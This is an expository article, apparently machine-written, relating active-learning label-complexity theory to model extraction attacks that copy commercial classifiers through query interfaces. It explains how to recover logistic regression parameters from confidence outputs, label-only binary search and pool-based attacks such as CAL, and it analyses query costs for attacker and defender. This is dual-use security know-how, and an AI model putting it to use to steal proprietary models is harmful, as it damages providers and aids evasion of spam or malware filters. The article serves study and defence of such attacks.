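# Label complexity bounds of active learning and the query cost of stealing classifiers

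## Stealing a classifier as a learning problem

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam". Companies train classifiers on private data and sell access to them through a query interface. A customer sends an input, pays a small fee and receives the predicted class, called the label. A customer who sends enough inputs and trains a new classifier on the labels ends up with a near copy of the original. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. Learning theorists have studied nearly the same activity since the 1980s. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, and the theory bounds how many labels the learner needs. When the learner is an attacker, the same theorems bound the number of queries needed to steal the classifier.

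### The attack

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, first demonstrated the attack on commercial prediction services, among them Amazon's and BigML's. They considered attackers who want to stop paying for queries, learn about the private training data, or evade a spam filter or malware detector by testing inputs on the copy. Learning about the training data is often easier with the whole model than through an interface. The classifier under attack is the victim, written $f^*$, and the attacker's copy is the surrogate, written $\hat h$.

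The difficulty of the attack depends on what the interface returns. Most of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned a confidence value with each label, which makes simple models easy to steal. A logistic regression on $m$ features computes the confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, so $\log(p/(1-p)) = w \cdot x + b$, and each answer supplies one linear equation in the $m+1$ unknown parameters. An attacker can send $m+1$ random inputs and solve the system. Some interfaces reveal even more by returning a counterfactual explanation, the nearest input that would have received the other label. For a linear classifier, one such answer can be enough to recover all the parameters, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

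A provider can withhold all this and return only labels. With two classes, each label carries at most one bit of information, and the attacker has to locate the victim's decision boundary from these labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues still copied several kinds of model this way, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values. Active learning theory describes this label-only interface.

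### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two ways for a surrogate to be good. Its accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the true label, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a study of how researchers evaluate these attacks, write the two measures for $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$ as

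$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat h(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat h(x_i) = f^*(x_i)\big).$$

Accuracy and fidelity coincide only if the victim makes no mistakes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that the two goals otherwise conflict, since a faithful copy has to reproduce the victim's errors and an accurate one should correct them. Suppose there are two classes and the victim is right on 90% of inputs. A surrogate with 95% fidelity then has an accuracy between 85% and 95%, depending on whether it disagrees with the victim on inputs that the victim got right or wrong. High accuracy guarantees less about fidelity. A surrogate that is also 90% accurate may err on an entirely different tenth of the inputs, in which case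 its fidelity is only 80%.

Fidelity is the measure to which the theory applies directly. A standard theorem about learning concerns pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label, and bounds the error $\Pr[h(x) \neq y]$ of the classifier $h$ that the learner outputs. Nothing in the proof requires $y$ to be true in any deeper sense. It is whatever the labeller supplied. In an extraction attack the victim is the labeller, so $y = f^*(x)$, and the error becomes

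$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) \neq f^*(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is a distribution over inputs. This is the disagreement rate, one minus fidelity. The true labels have dropped out of the problem, and a theorem that promises low error now promises close agreement with the victim, mistakes included.

Any claim about fidelity needs to state the distribution $D$, because the same surrogate can have high fidelity on one distribution and low fidelity on another. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on test data resembling the victim's training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. Someone who wants to resell the victim's service cares about disagreement on the test data, while someone looking for inputs that fool the victim may care more about unusual or perturbed inputs.

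Functional equivalence requires the copy to agree with the original classifier on every input, which can take an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small neural networks whose output is nonzero on at most a $p^{-k}$ share of the inputs, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take and the network has $3k$ units in its hidden layer. An attacker may need about $p^k$ queries to find that region. With 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and $k = 4$, that is over four billion queries to find a difference that very few customers would encounter. Nearly all of the theory therefore allows a small disagreement rate.

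### What a passive attacker pays

The attacker picks the surrogate from a set $H$ of classifiers, called the attacker's class, such as all linear classifiers or all decision trees up to a certain size. The usual measure of how rich a class is is its VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, thresholds on a line label everything from some point rightwards 1 and everything else 0. They have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single input either label, but no threshold can label the left one of two inputs 1 and the right one 0. Linear classifiers on $m$ features have VC dimension $m+1$.

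If the victim belongs to $H$, the problem is realizable, as it is for an attacker who knows from the documentation that the service runs a logistic regression. If the victim lies outside $H$, the attacker is misspecified. This is probably the more common case, since providers do not always disclose what they run (in 2016, Google did not even name its training algorithm). A misspecified attacker cannot reduce disagreement below the best-in-class disagreement $\nu$, the lowest disagreement rate with the victim that any member of $H$ reaches. If the best linear imitation of a neural network disagrees with it on 8% of inputs, then $\nu = 0.08$, and no number of queries will produce a linear surrogate with more than 92% fidelity.

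Queries can bring the surrogate's disagreement rate closer to its minimum, $\nu$. The excess disagreement $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate minus $\nu$, so in the realizable case, where $\nu = 0$, it equals the disagreement rate. Since the inputs may be an unlucky draw, the guarantees allow a failure probability $\delta$. The probably approximately correct (PAC) sample complexity is the number of randomly drawn labelled inputs that a learner needs to reach excess disagreement $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A passive attacker, who sends random inputs to the victim and never adapts to the answers, needs exactly this many queries.

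For the realizable case the answer is known up to constant factors. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed a gap of several decades between the upper and lower bounds by proving that

$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

labelled examples are both sufficient and, for the worst distribution, necessary. The $1/\varepsilon$ has a simple origin. Suppose two candidates for the victim differ only on a region of probability $\varepsilon$. A random input misses that region with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ random inputs all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To push this below $\delta$ takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ inputs, and nearly all of them teach the attacker nothing about which candidate is right. (Hanneke's optimal learner takes a majority vote over many classifiers. The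 plainer method of outputting any member of $H$ that fits all the labels can cost an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on $d$.)

The misspecified rate is worse, and how much worse depends on $\nu$. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* ("agnostic" is the theorists' word for learning without the assumption that the labeller belongs to the class), give upper and lower bounds which agree, up to logarithmic factors, that after $n$ random labels the excess disagreement is about

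$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{\nu d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n},$$

leaving out the terms in $\delta$. To make the first term smaller than $\varepsilon$ takes $n \approx d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and to make the second smaller takes $n \approx d/\varepsilon$. Together that is about $d(\nu+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. As long as $\nu$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, this is the realizable rate again within a factor of two. Once $\nu$ dominates, halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the bill. Take $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignore constants. A realizable attacker needs about 1,000 labels to reach 99% fidelity. A misspecified attacker with $\nu = 0.1$ needs about 11,000, and gets 89%.

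The agnostic rate may be too pessimistic for extraction, because it also covers labellers that give different labels to the same input. A victim always gives the same input the same label, unless its owner randomizes the answers as a defence. *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* (Ben-David and Urner, 2014) studies learning from a fixed labelling function outside the class, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the results. They depend on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its members differ.

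If $K$ is finite, consistency helps because the attacker can memorize the label of every input already sent and is uncertain only about the rest. The number of queries then falls to roughly $K^{1/3}d^{2/3}/\varepsilon$, again omitting the terms in $\delta$. But two linear classifiers on real-valued features differ on infinitely many inputs, and so do two typical trees or networks. For classes of infinite diameter, the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case even with consistent labels, and for some of them it grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$. So a passive attacker with an ordinary model class should not expect the victim's consistency to improve the rate.

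### Choosing the queries

Passive attackers waste most of their queries on inputs whose labels they could have predicted. An active attacker tries to avoid this, and how well that works depends on which inputs the attacker may send. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, set three models side by side, in order of increasing freedom:

- With passive queries, the inputs are independent random draws from $D$ and the attacker obtains a label for each.
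- With pool queries, the attacker first collects a large pool of unlabelled inputs from $D$, and then decides one at a time, in the light of earlier answers, which of them to send.
- With synthesized queries, which the older literature calls membership queries, the attacker may construct any input at all, including inputs that would never occur in nature.

The label complexity is the number of label requests that suffices for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It does not count unlabelled inputs. In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) treat these as so easy to obtain that they assume an unlimited supply, and they expect their own methods to use a great many.

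Counting only labels is mostly reasonable for an attacker, because the provider charges for answers and photographs from the web cost almost nothing. Jagielski and colleagues used unlabelled inputs from a public set of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier trained on a billion proprietary ones. It is less reasonable when the inputs are hard to obtain, as medical records are.

### Example: a threshold on a line

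Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the victim gives label 1 to every $x \geq \theta$ and label 0 to the rest. The attacker knows all of this except the value of $\theta$, which it wants to find. A surrogate with threshold $t$ disagrees with the victim exactly on the inputs between $t$ and $\theta$, so its disagreement rate is $|t - \theta|$. The target disagreement rate is $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

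A passive attacker sends $n$ random numbers. The answers show only that $\theta$ lies between the largest number with label 0 and the smallest with label 1, a gap whose average width is about $2/n$. The midpoint of the gap is off by at most half its width, so about $1/\varepsilon$ = 1,000 labels bring the surrogate within 0.001 on average. (To get there in 95% of attempts takes about 1,500.)

An attacker who can synthesize queries first asks for the label of 0.5. If the label is 1, then $\theta$ is at most 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; if it is 0, the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that contains $\theta$, so its width after $k$ queries is $2^{-k}$. Narrowing it to $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, which is 10 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and 20 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.000001, compared with 1,000 and a million labels respectively for passive learning. This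 saving is called exponential because the label complexity grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while that of passive learning grows with a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

A pool works just as well in this example. The attacker collects 1,000 unlabelled numbers, sorts them, and runs the binary search over their ranks. The labels can switch from 0 to 1 in 1,001 places, and ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so ten labels are enough to infer the other 990. The surrogate is the same one the passive attacker would have built from all 1,000 labels. The attacker still needs the 1,000 inputs but queries only ten of them.

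Thresholds are unusually easy to learn with queries. In richer classes, the classifiers that remain plausible after many answers can still disagree throughout the input space, so there may be no query that rules out a large share of them. The disagreement coefficient, which is standard in upper bounds on label complexity, measures the extent of this disagreement. For some classes, including linear classifiers in the plane, the rate depends on whether queries are drawn from a pool or synthesized. Binary search also relies heavily on realizability. If the victim is not quite a threshold and gives label 1 in a small region far to the left of $\theta$, one query in that region sends the search into the wrong half, and no later query corrects the mistake. Exponential savings are generally lost under misspecification, but Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than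 Passive Learning* that choosing the queries still reduces the leading term in the number of queries needed, by a factor proportional to $\nu$.

### The extraction experiment

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) formally defined model extraction as a learning problem in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. In their extraction experiment, a server holds a victim classifier $f^*$ from a publicly known class $H$, and the attacker can make up to $q$ queries. In each round the attacker sends any input $x$ and the server returns $f^*(x)$. The attacker then outputs a surrogate $\hat h$ and succeeds if $\mathrm{Err}(\hat h) \leq \varepsilon$, for an error function $\mathrm{Err}$ chosen beforehand. An attacker who succeeds with probability at least $\gamma$ against every victim in $H$ implements an "$\varepsilon$-extraction attack" of complexity $q$ and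 confidence $\gamma$.

By their Observation 1, if a learner with synthesized queries reaches error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ after $q(\varepsilon,\delta)$ queries, then it yields an $\varepsilon$-extraction attack of complexity $q(\varepsilon,\delta)$ and confidence $1-\delta$. In the proof, the attacker runs the learner and forwards each of its queries to the server, which replies with $f^*(x)$, the label the learner needs. The learner uses no other information, so the attacker can take its output as the surrogate, which has error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

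So the binary search above is an extraction attack with ten queries. The converse also holds, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not state it. By the same definitions, an attacker who succeeds in the experiment is a learner with synthesized queries. For defenders, this means that a proof that every such learner needs at least $q$ queries also proves that every label-only attack on the class needs at least $q$ queries, at the same error and confidence.

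Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about $D$, so they use synthesized queries and measure error without reference to $D$. A low error therefore doesn't guarantee that the surrogate agrees with the victim on real inputs. For linear classifiers through the origin, they use the distance $\|w^* - w\|$ between the unit vectors that define the victim and the surrogate. If $D$ looks the same in every direction, a small distance $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a disagreement rate of about $\varepsilon/\pi$. For other distributions, a small distance may not mean a low disagreement rate. In the threshold example, suppose that nearly all real inputs fall within 0.0001 of $\theta$. Ten bisections of the interval from 0 to 1 place the surrogate within 0.001 of $\theta$, but it may still disagree with the victim on half of the inputs customers send.

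Wang and Dughmi make the general point that if the learner has neither samples from the distribution nor prior knowledge of it, an adversary can put all of the probability on points the learner never queried. They therefore let the learner draw unlabelled samples from $D$ alongside its synthesized queries. Drawing these samples uses no labels, and with them the argument for Observation 1 also holds for fidelity.

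The argument also holds for pool queries, provided that the attacker can collect a pool from $D$. Every upper bound on the label complexity of pool-based learning is then an upper bound on the number of queries needed to steal the classifier. Lower bounds for pool-based learning apply only to attackers who query nothing outside the pool, and a query interface does not normally enforce that restriction.

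## Upper bounds when the victim belongs to the attacker's class

Binary search finds a threshold quickly because each answer also settles the labels of many inputs the attacker never sends. In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published a method, called CAL after their initials, that infers labels in the same way for any class of classifiers. CAL uses only pool queries, so an attacker with a pool can run it against any victim in the class $H$.

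### The CAL algorithm

The attacker keeps track of the version space $V$, the set of all members of $H$ that are consistent with every label seen so far. At the start $V$ is the whole of $H$. The attacker then repeats four steps:

1. Draw an input $x$ from the distribution $D$.
2. Check whether all members of $V$ give $x$ the same label.
3. If they do, record that label without querying the victim.
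4. If they do not, send $x$ to the victim and remove from $V$ every classifier that contradicts the answer.

When the query budget runs out, the attacker outputs any remaining member of $V$ as the surrogate.

*Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a test for step 2 that avoids listing the members of $V$, which is usually infinite. The attacker searches $H$ for one classifier that fits all earlier labels and gives $x$ the label 1, and for another that fits them and gives $x$ the other label. If both exist, members of $V$ disagree on $x$. For linear classifiers, each search is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

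The labels recorded in step 3 are always correct because the victim is always in $V$. It starts in $V$ because the problem is realizable, and step 4 removes only classifiers that contradict one of the victim's answers. So if all members of $V$ agree on $x$, their common label is $f^*(x)$.

It follows that paying for that label would have been pointless, since the answer could not have removed anything from $V$. After $m$ inputs, the version space is therefore exactly the one that a passive attacker would have reached by querying all $m$, as Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, point out. The surrogate has the same guarantee as one trained on $m$ purchased labels, and the only open question is how many of the $m$ the attacker had to buy. (None of this holds for a misspecified attacker, who may infer wrong labels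 and can end up with an empty version space.)

Suppose the victim is a threshold on a line, labelling inputs 1 from a point $z$ onward and 0 before it. The version space consists of the thresholds in the gap between the inputs labelled 0 and those labelled 1, so the attacker needs to query a new input only if it falls in this gap. That happens when the new input is closer to $z$ than every earlier input on the same side. Among $t$ random inputs, the last to arrive is the closest on its side with probability about $2/t$. Summing this over 1,000 inputs gives about 14 queries if $z$ is near the middle, while binary search over 1,000 sorted inputs took ten.

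The CAL attacker needs a few more queries because it takes the inputs in the order in which they arrive. It never queries an input whose label it could infer, but it queries one at the very edge of the gap as readily as one in the middle, which would be more informative. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, reports that researchers call such methods "mellow" because they make no effort to find especially informative inputs.

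An attacker running CAL can also tell when to stop. Wherever the members of $V$ all agree, they agree with the victim, so the surrogate's disagreement rate is at most the probability that members of $V$ disagree with each other on a random input. The attacker can estimate this probability from fresh unlabelled inputs, without querying the victim. A passive attacker who knows that the problem is realizable could run the same check, but would have queried the victim on every training input.

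### The disagreement coefficient

The number of queries depends on how quickly the version space stops disagreeing as its members get closer to the victim. Two definitions make this precise. The region of disagreement of a set $V$ of classifiers is

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq h'(x) \text{ for some } h, h' \in V\},$$

and the ball of radius $r$ around the victim is the set of classifiers in $H$ whose disagreement rate with it is at most $r$:

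$$B(f^*, r) = \{h \in H : \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f^*(x)] \leq r\}.$$

Each classifier in the ball disagrees with the victim on at most a share $r$ of inputs. But different classifiers can disagree with it on different inputs, and the region of disagreement contains all of these inputs together. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how much larger than $r$ the region can be:

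$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \max\left\{1,\ \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr_{x \sim D}[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(f^*, r))]}{r}\right\}.$$

Since a probability is at most 1, $\theta(\varepsilon)$ lies between 1 and $1/\varepsilon$. Suppose that every classifier left in the version space agrees with the victim on at least 99% of inputs. If $\theta = 2$, the attacker needs to query at most 2% of later inputs. If $\theta = 100$, some of these classifiers may disagree on every input, in which case the attacker can't infer any labels without querying the victim. $\theta$ can be this large even for very simple classes, such as intervals on a line when the victim's interval is tiny.

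Under the uniform distribution on $[0, 1]$, the disagreement rate of two thresholds is the distance between them, so the ball of radius $r$ around $z$ contains the thresholds from $z - r$ to $z + r$. These disagree exactly on the inputs in that range, which has probability $2r$, or less if it extends past 0 or 1. So $\theta = 2$.

Homogeneous halfspaces are linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Such a classifier labels an input according to the sign of $w \cdot x$ for a unit vector $w$, and in $d$ dimensions the class has VC dimension $d$. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. Two halfspaces whose vectors form an angle $\alpha$ then disagree on a share $\alpha/\pi$ of the inputs, so the ball of radius $r$ contains every $w$ within an angle $\pi r$ of the victim's vector $w^*$. Some member of the ball disagrees with the victim about $x$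 whenever $x$ lies within the same angle of the victim's boundary, which for small $r$ means

$$|w^* \cdot x| \leq \sin(\pi r) \approx \pi r.$$

The probability of this band depends on the dimension. On a high-dimensional sphere, $w^* \cdot x$ is approximately normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its density near zero is about $\sqrt{d/2\pi}$. The band has width $2\pi r$ and thus probability of about $\sqrt{2\pi d}\, r$, which makes $\theta$ about $2.5\sqrt{d}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Hanneke gives the rigorous bounds, which he first derived in 2007:

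$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{d} \leq \theta \leq \pi\sqrt{d}.$$

The $\sqrt{d}$ arises because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given hyperplane through its centre. A slight tilt of the boundary changes few labels, but a large share of the inputs change label under at least one such tilt.

The coefficient depends on the distribution as well as on the class and the victim, which matters to an attacker whose pool only roughly resembles customers' inputs. Hanneke shows that if two distributions assign every event probabilities within a factor of two of each other, their coefficients differ by at most a factor of four, and that the coefficient of a mixture of two distributions is no larger than the sum of their coefficients. An attacker may also want high fidelity on each of several customer groups. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, prove that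 for $G$ groups about $G \cdot d \cdot \theta \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries suffice, where $\theta$ is the largest coefficient of any group, even if a different member of the class fits each group.

For general linear classifiers, the known results are encouraging but often give little information about actual numbers. According to Wiener and colleagues, $\theta$ stays below a constant as $\varepsilon$ shrinks if the inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region and the victim's boundary crosses that region at a point where the density is continuous. The constant depends on the distribution and the victim, and may be large. For mixtures of a fixed number of Gaussians with $k$ uncorrelated features, their bound on $\theta$ is of order $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{k-1}$, which implies exponential savings once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With ten features and the constants set to one,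 however, this bound is weaker than the trivial bound $\theta \leq 1/\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon$ drops to about $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

### Deriving the bound

To count the queries, one needs to know how close to the victim the classifiers in the version space are after $t$ inputs. As in the passive case, a classifier with disagreement rate $r$ fits $t$ random labels with probability at most $e^{-rt}$. The class may be infinite, but a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $t$ inputs in at most about $(et/d)^d$ ways, so in effect there are only that many candidates. The probability that any candidate with a disagreement rate above $r$ is still in the version space is then at most about $(et/d)^d e^{-rt}$. (A full proof has to allow for the fact that the candidates depend on the inputs drawn, which changes only the constants.) This probability falls below $\delta$ once

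$$r \geq \frac{d\ln(et/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

Leaving out constants and the term in $\delta$, every remaining classifier is within $r_t \approx d \ln(t)/t$ of the victim. The version space is thus contained in the ball $B(f^*, r_t)$, and the attacker queries the next input with probability at most

$$\Pr[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(f^*, r_t))] \leq \theta \, r_t \approx \frac{\theta\, d \ln t}{t}.$$

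Summing this over $t = 1, \dots, m$ gives about $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta\, d\,(\ln m)^2$ queries. The number of inputs $m$ must be large enough for a passive attacker to reach disagreement rate $\varepsilon$, so $m$ is about $d/\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor. The label complexity of CAL is therefore at most of order $\theta\, d \log^2(d/\varepsilon)$. Compared with the $d/\varepsilon$ labels that passive learning needs, this bound replaces the factor $1/\varepsilon$ with $\theta \log^2(d/\varepsilon)$.

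A more careful argument saves most of one logarithm. Suppose that all remaining classifiers are within $r$ of the victim, and consider only the inputs that arrive in the region of disagreement of that ball. They are random draws from a region of probability at most $\theta r$. A classifier whose disagreement rate is still above $r/2$ must disagree with the victim on a share of at least

$$\frac{r/2}{\theta r} = \frac{1}{2\theta}$$

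of this region. Removing all such classifiers is an ordinary passive learning problem inside the region, with target disagreement rate $1/(2\theta)$, and takes about $\theta\, d \log \theta$ labels. So the price of halving the disagreement rate does not depend on how small it already is. Getting from 1 to $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings.

The published bound has this form. Wiener and colleagues, who credit it to Hanneke, state that for some universal constant $c$ the label complexity of CAL is at most

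$$c\;\theta(\varepsilon)\left(d \ln\big(e\,\theta(\varepsilon)\big) + \ln\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\right)\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The leading behaviour is $\theta \cdot d \cdot \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The factor $\ln(e\theta)$ comes from the passive problem inside the region, and the last term in the bracket comes from dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among the halvings. The theorem establishes how the number of queries grows, but its constant is too large for an attacker to use it to set a query limit. For a closely related bound on the number of queries after $m$ inputs, Wiener and colleagues give constants that multiply to more than 1,800. They chose these constants to simplify the proof, and CAL does far better on thresholds.

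CAL reduces the number of labels the attacker needs from the victim, but not the number of inputs. To reach the same version space as a passive attacker, it has to process as many inputs, about $d/\varepsilon$ or slightly more. At 99.99% fidelity and $d = 64$, that is at least 640,000 inputs, nearly all of which the attacker labels without querying the victim.

The disagreement coefficient is close to the right quantity for CAL, not only convenient for the proof. Wiener and colleagues prove that, whenever passive learning needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels (which is typical), the label complexity of CAL is polylogarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ if and only if $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. So if $\theta(\varepsilon)$ grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, a better analysis cannot show that CAL achieves exponential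 savings.

The bound from $\theta$ can still be too large by a factor of $d$. Wiener and colleagues obtain a tighter one from the smallest subset of the labelled inputs that leaves the same version space as all of them. For a threshold, this subset consists of the two inputs on either side of the gap. An attacker who runs CAL must request at least as many labels as the subset contains, because fewer labels could not produce the same version space. Up to logarithmic factors, the attacker requests no more labels than the largest such subset at any point in the run contains. For unions of $k$ evenly spaced intervals, the bound from $\theta$ grows as $k^2$, while the number of labels needed grows as $k$.

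### A halfspace in 64 dimensions

Suppose the victim is a homogeneous halfspace in 64 dimensions and the inputs are uniform on the sphere. The table compares three growth rates, calculated with all constants set to one and lower-order factors left out. The CAL rate uses $\theta = \sqrt{64} = 8$. The last column shows the rate of the improved methods for halfspaces, which avoid the factor $\theta$.

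| Disagreement rate $\varepsilon$ | Fidelity | Passive, $d/\varepsilon$ | CAL, $\theta\, d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Improved, $d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 6,400 | about 3,400 | about 425 |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 640,000 | about 6,800 | about 850 |

Raising fidelity from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the passive attacker's label count by 100 but only doubles the other two. The CAL rate is about half the passive one at 99% and smaller by a factor of about 94 at 99.99%. Below roughly 97.7% fidelity, the CAL rate is higher than the passive one and the bound is uninformative, since an attacker who runs CAL never requests more labels than a passive attacker who processes the same inputs.

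With more realistic constants, CAL would lose its advantage at 99%. The actual $\theta$ is about 20, not 8, which raises the CAL figure to about 8,500, more than the passive 6,400. The omitted factor $\ln(e\theta)$ would raise it further. At 99.99%, CAL would keep its advantage even if its figure were ten times as high, because 68,000 is about a ninth of the passive figure.

Choosing queries well helps most when the attacker wants a nearly perfect copy. The theorem guarantees little benefit from CAL for an attacker satisfied with 95% fidelity, who might as well send random inputs. A provider who relies on theft requiring many queries should worry more about an attacker who needs to reproduce the victim's rare mistakes, because in the realizable case, gaining the last fractions of a percent of fidelity with CAL takes few additional queries.

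### Removing the factor √d

The extra factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ in CAL's label complexity for halfspaces is avoidable. It arises because CAL queries an input whenever even one classifier in the version space disagrees with the rest, however unusual that classifier is. On the sphere, for most inputs in the region of disagreement, only unusual classifiers disagree with the rest.

Suppose a halfspace's vector $w$ forms a small angle $\alpha$ with the victim's vector $w^*$. The two classifiers disagree about $x$ only if $|w^* \cdot x|$ is smaller than about $\alpha$ times the size of $x$'s component in the direction of the tilt. In $d$ dimensions, the component of $x$ in any one direction typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so nearly all of their disagreements lie within about $\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ of the victim's boundary. But the region of disagreement of the whole ball of halfspaces within angle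 $\alpha$ of the victim extends to a distance of $\alpha$, because each input that far out has its label changed by some tilt that points almost exactly at it. The CAL attacker therefore queries inputs throughout the wider band, even though nearly all of any one halfspace's disagreements with the victim lie in the narrower one.

Margin-based methods query only inputs in a narrow band around the current surrogate's boundary. In each round the attacker fits a halfspace to labels from the band, then halves the band's width for the next round. Outside the band the attacker uses the surrogate's labels. Unlike CAL's inferences, these labels are sometimes wrong, but only on a share of inputs within the error allowed for that round. The band's probability is proportional to the current disagreement rate, without the $\sqrt{d}$ factor, so about $d$ labels per round are enough, and the total is of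 order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$.

*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) notes that the analyses of margin-based methods cover only linear classifiers under the uniform distribution on the sphere and under log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies are log-concave, but a distribution with two separate clusters is not, because a log-concave density has only one peak. An attacker can rescale and decorrelate the features but cannot merge the clusters that spam and ordinary mail might form. The guarantee does not cover such data, though querying near the boundary may still work well.

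Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore looked for a method that works for any class and any distribution. Their method uses a confidence-rated predictor, a classifier that may abstain. The attack proceeds in rounds, and the target disagreement rate $\varepsilon_k$ in round $k$ is half that of the previous round. At the start of each round, the attacker gives the predictor the current version space $V$ and a fresh set of unlabelled inputs. The predictor labels each input or abstains. For every classifier in $V$, the predictor's label may differ from that classifier's on at most a fraction $\eta = \varepsilon_k/64$ of the inputs. The victim is in $V$, so this also limits how often the predictor's labels differ from the victim's. A linear program finds the predictor that abstains least under this constraint. The attacker then queries the victim only on inputs where the predictor abstains.

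CAL corresponds to the special case $\eta = 0$. If the predictor may not contradict any member of $V$ even once, it has to abstain on the whole region of disagreement. Allowing a small $\eta$ lets it assign labels where only a few unusual classifiers object. Let $\phi(r, \eta)$ be the smallest probability of abstaining for the ball of radius $r$ around the victim. In the realizable case, Zhang and Chaudhuri obtain essentially the CAL bound with $\theta(\varepsilon)$ replaced by the largest value of

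$$\frac{\phi(\varepsilon_k,\ \varepsilon_k/256)}{\varepsilon_k}$$

over the rounds. This is never larger than $\theta(\varepsilon)$. For homogeneous halfspaces and log-concave distributions with uncorrelated, equally scaled features, $\phi(r, \eta)/r$ is at most of order $\log(r/\eta)$, which is a constant when $\eta = r/256$. The best known bound on $\theta$ in the same setting is of order $\sqrt{d}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of queries is then at most of order

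$$\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d + \ln\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

which matches the margin-based methods. Disagreement-based methods like CAL have a bound of order $d^{3/2}\ln^2(1/\varepsilon)$, up to smaller factors.

The general method needs a number of unlabelled samples that grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, compared with about $d/\varepsilon$ for CAL. In the 64-dimensional example, with constants again set to one, it needs 640,000 unlabelled inputs at 99% fidelity and 6.4 billion at 99.99%. Its linear program also has a constraint for every way $V$ can label the sample, which can mean up to $(en/d)^d$ constraints for $n$ inputs. The result is a warning to providers that low label complexity is possible for more classes than halfspaces, but the method looks impractical as an attack in most cases, at least in this form. For halfspaces, the margin-based methods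 reach the same rate with much simpler computations.

### Logistic regression with random labels

All of these methods discard a classifier when it contradicts the victim, or soon after. They cannot do this if the victim's answers are random. Suppose a provider runs a logistic regression and returns label 1 with the probability the model assigns to it, instead of returning the more likely label. Every answer is then compatible with every candidate model, and there is no region of disagreement to query.

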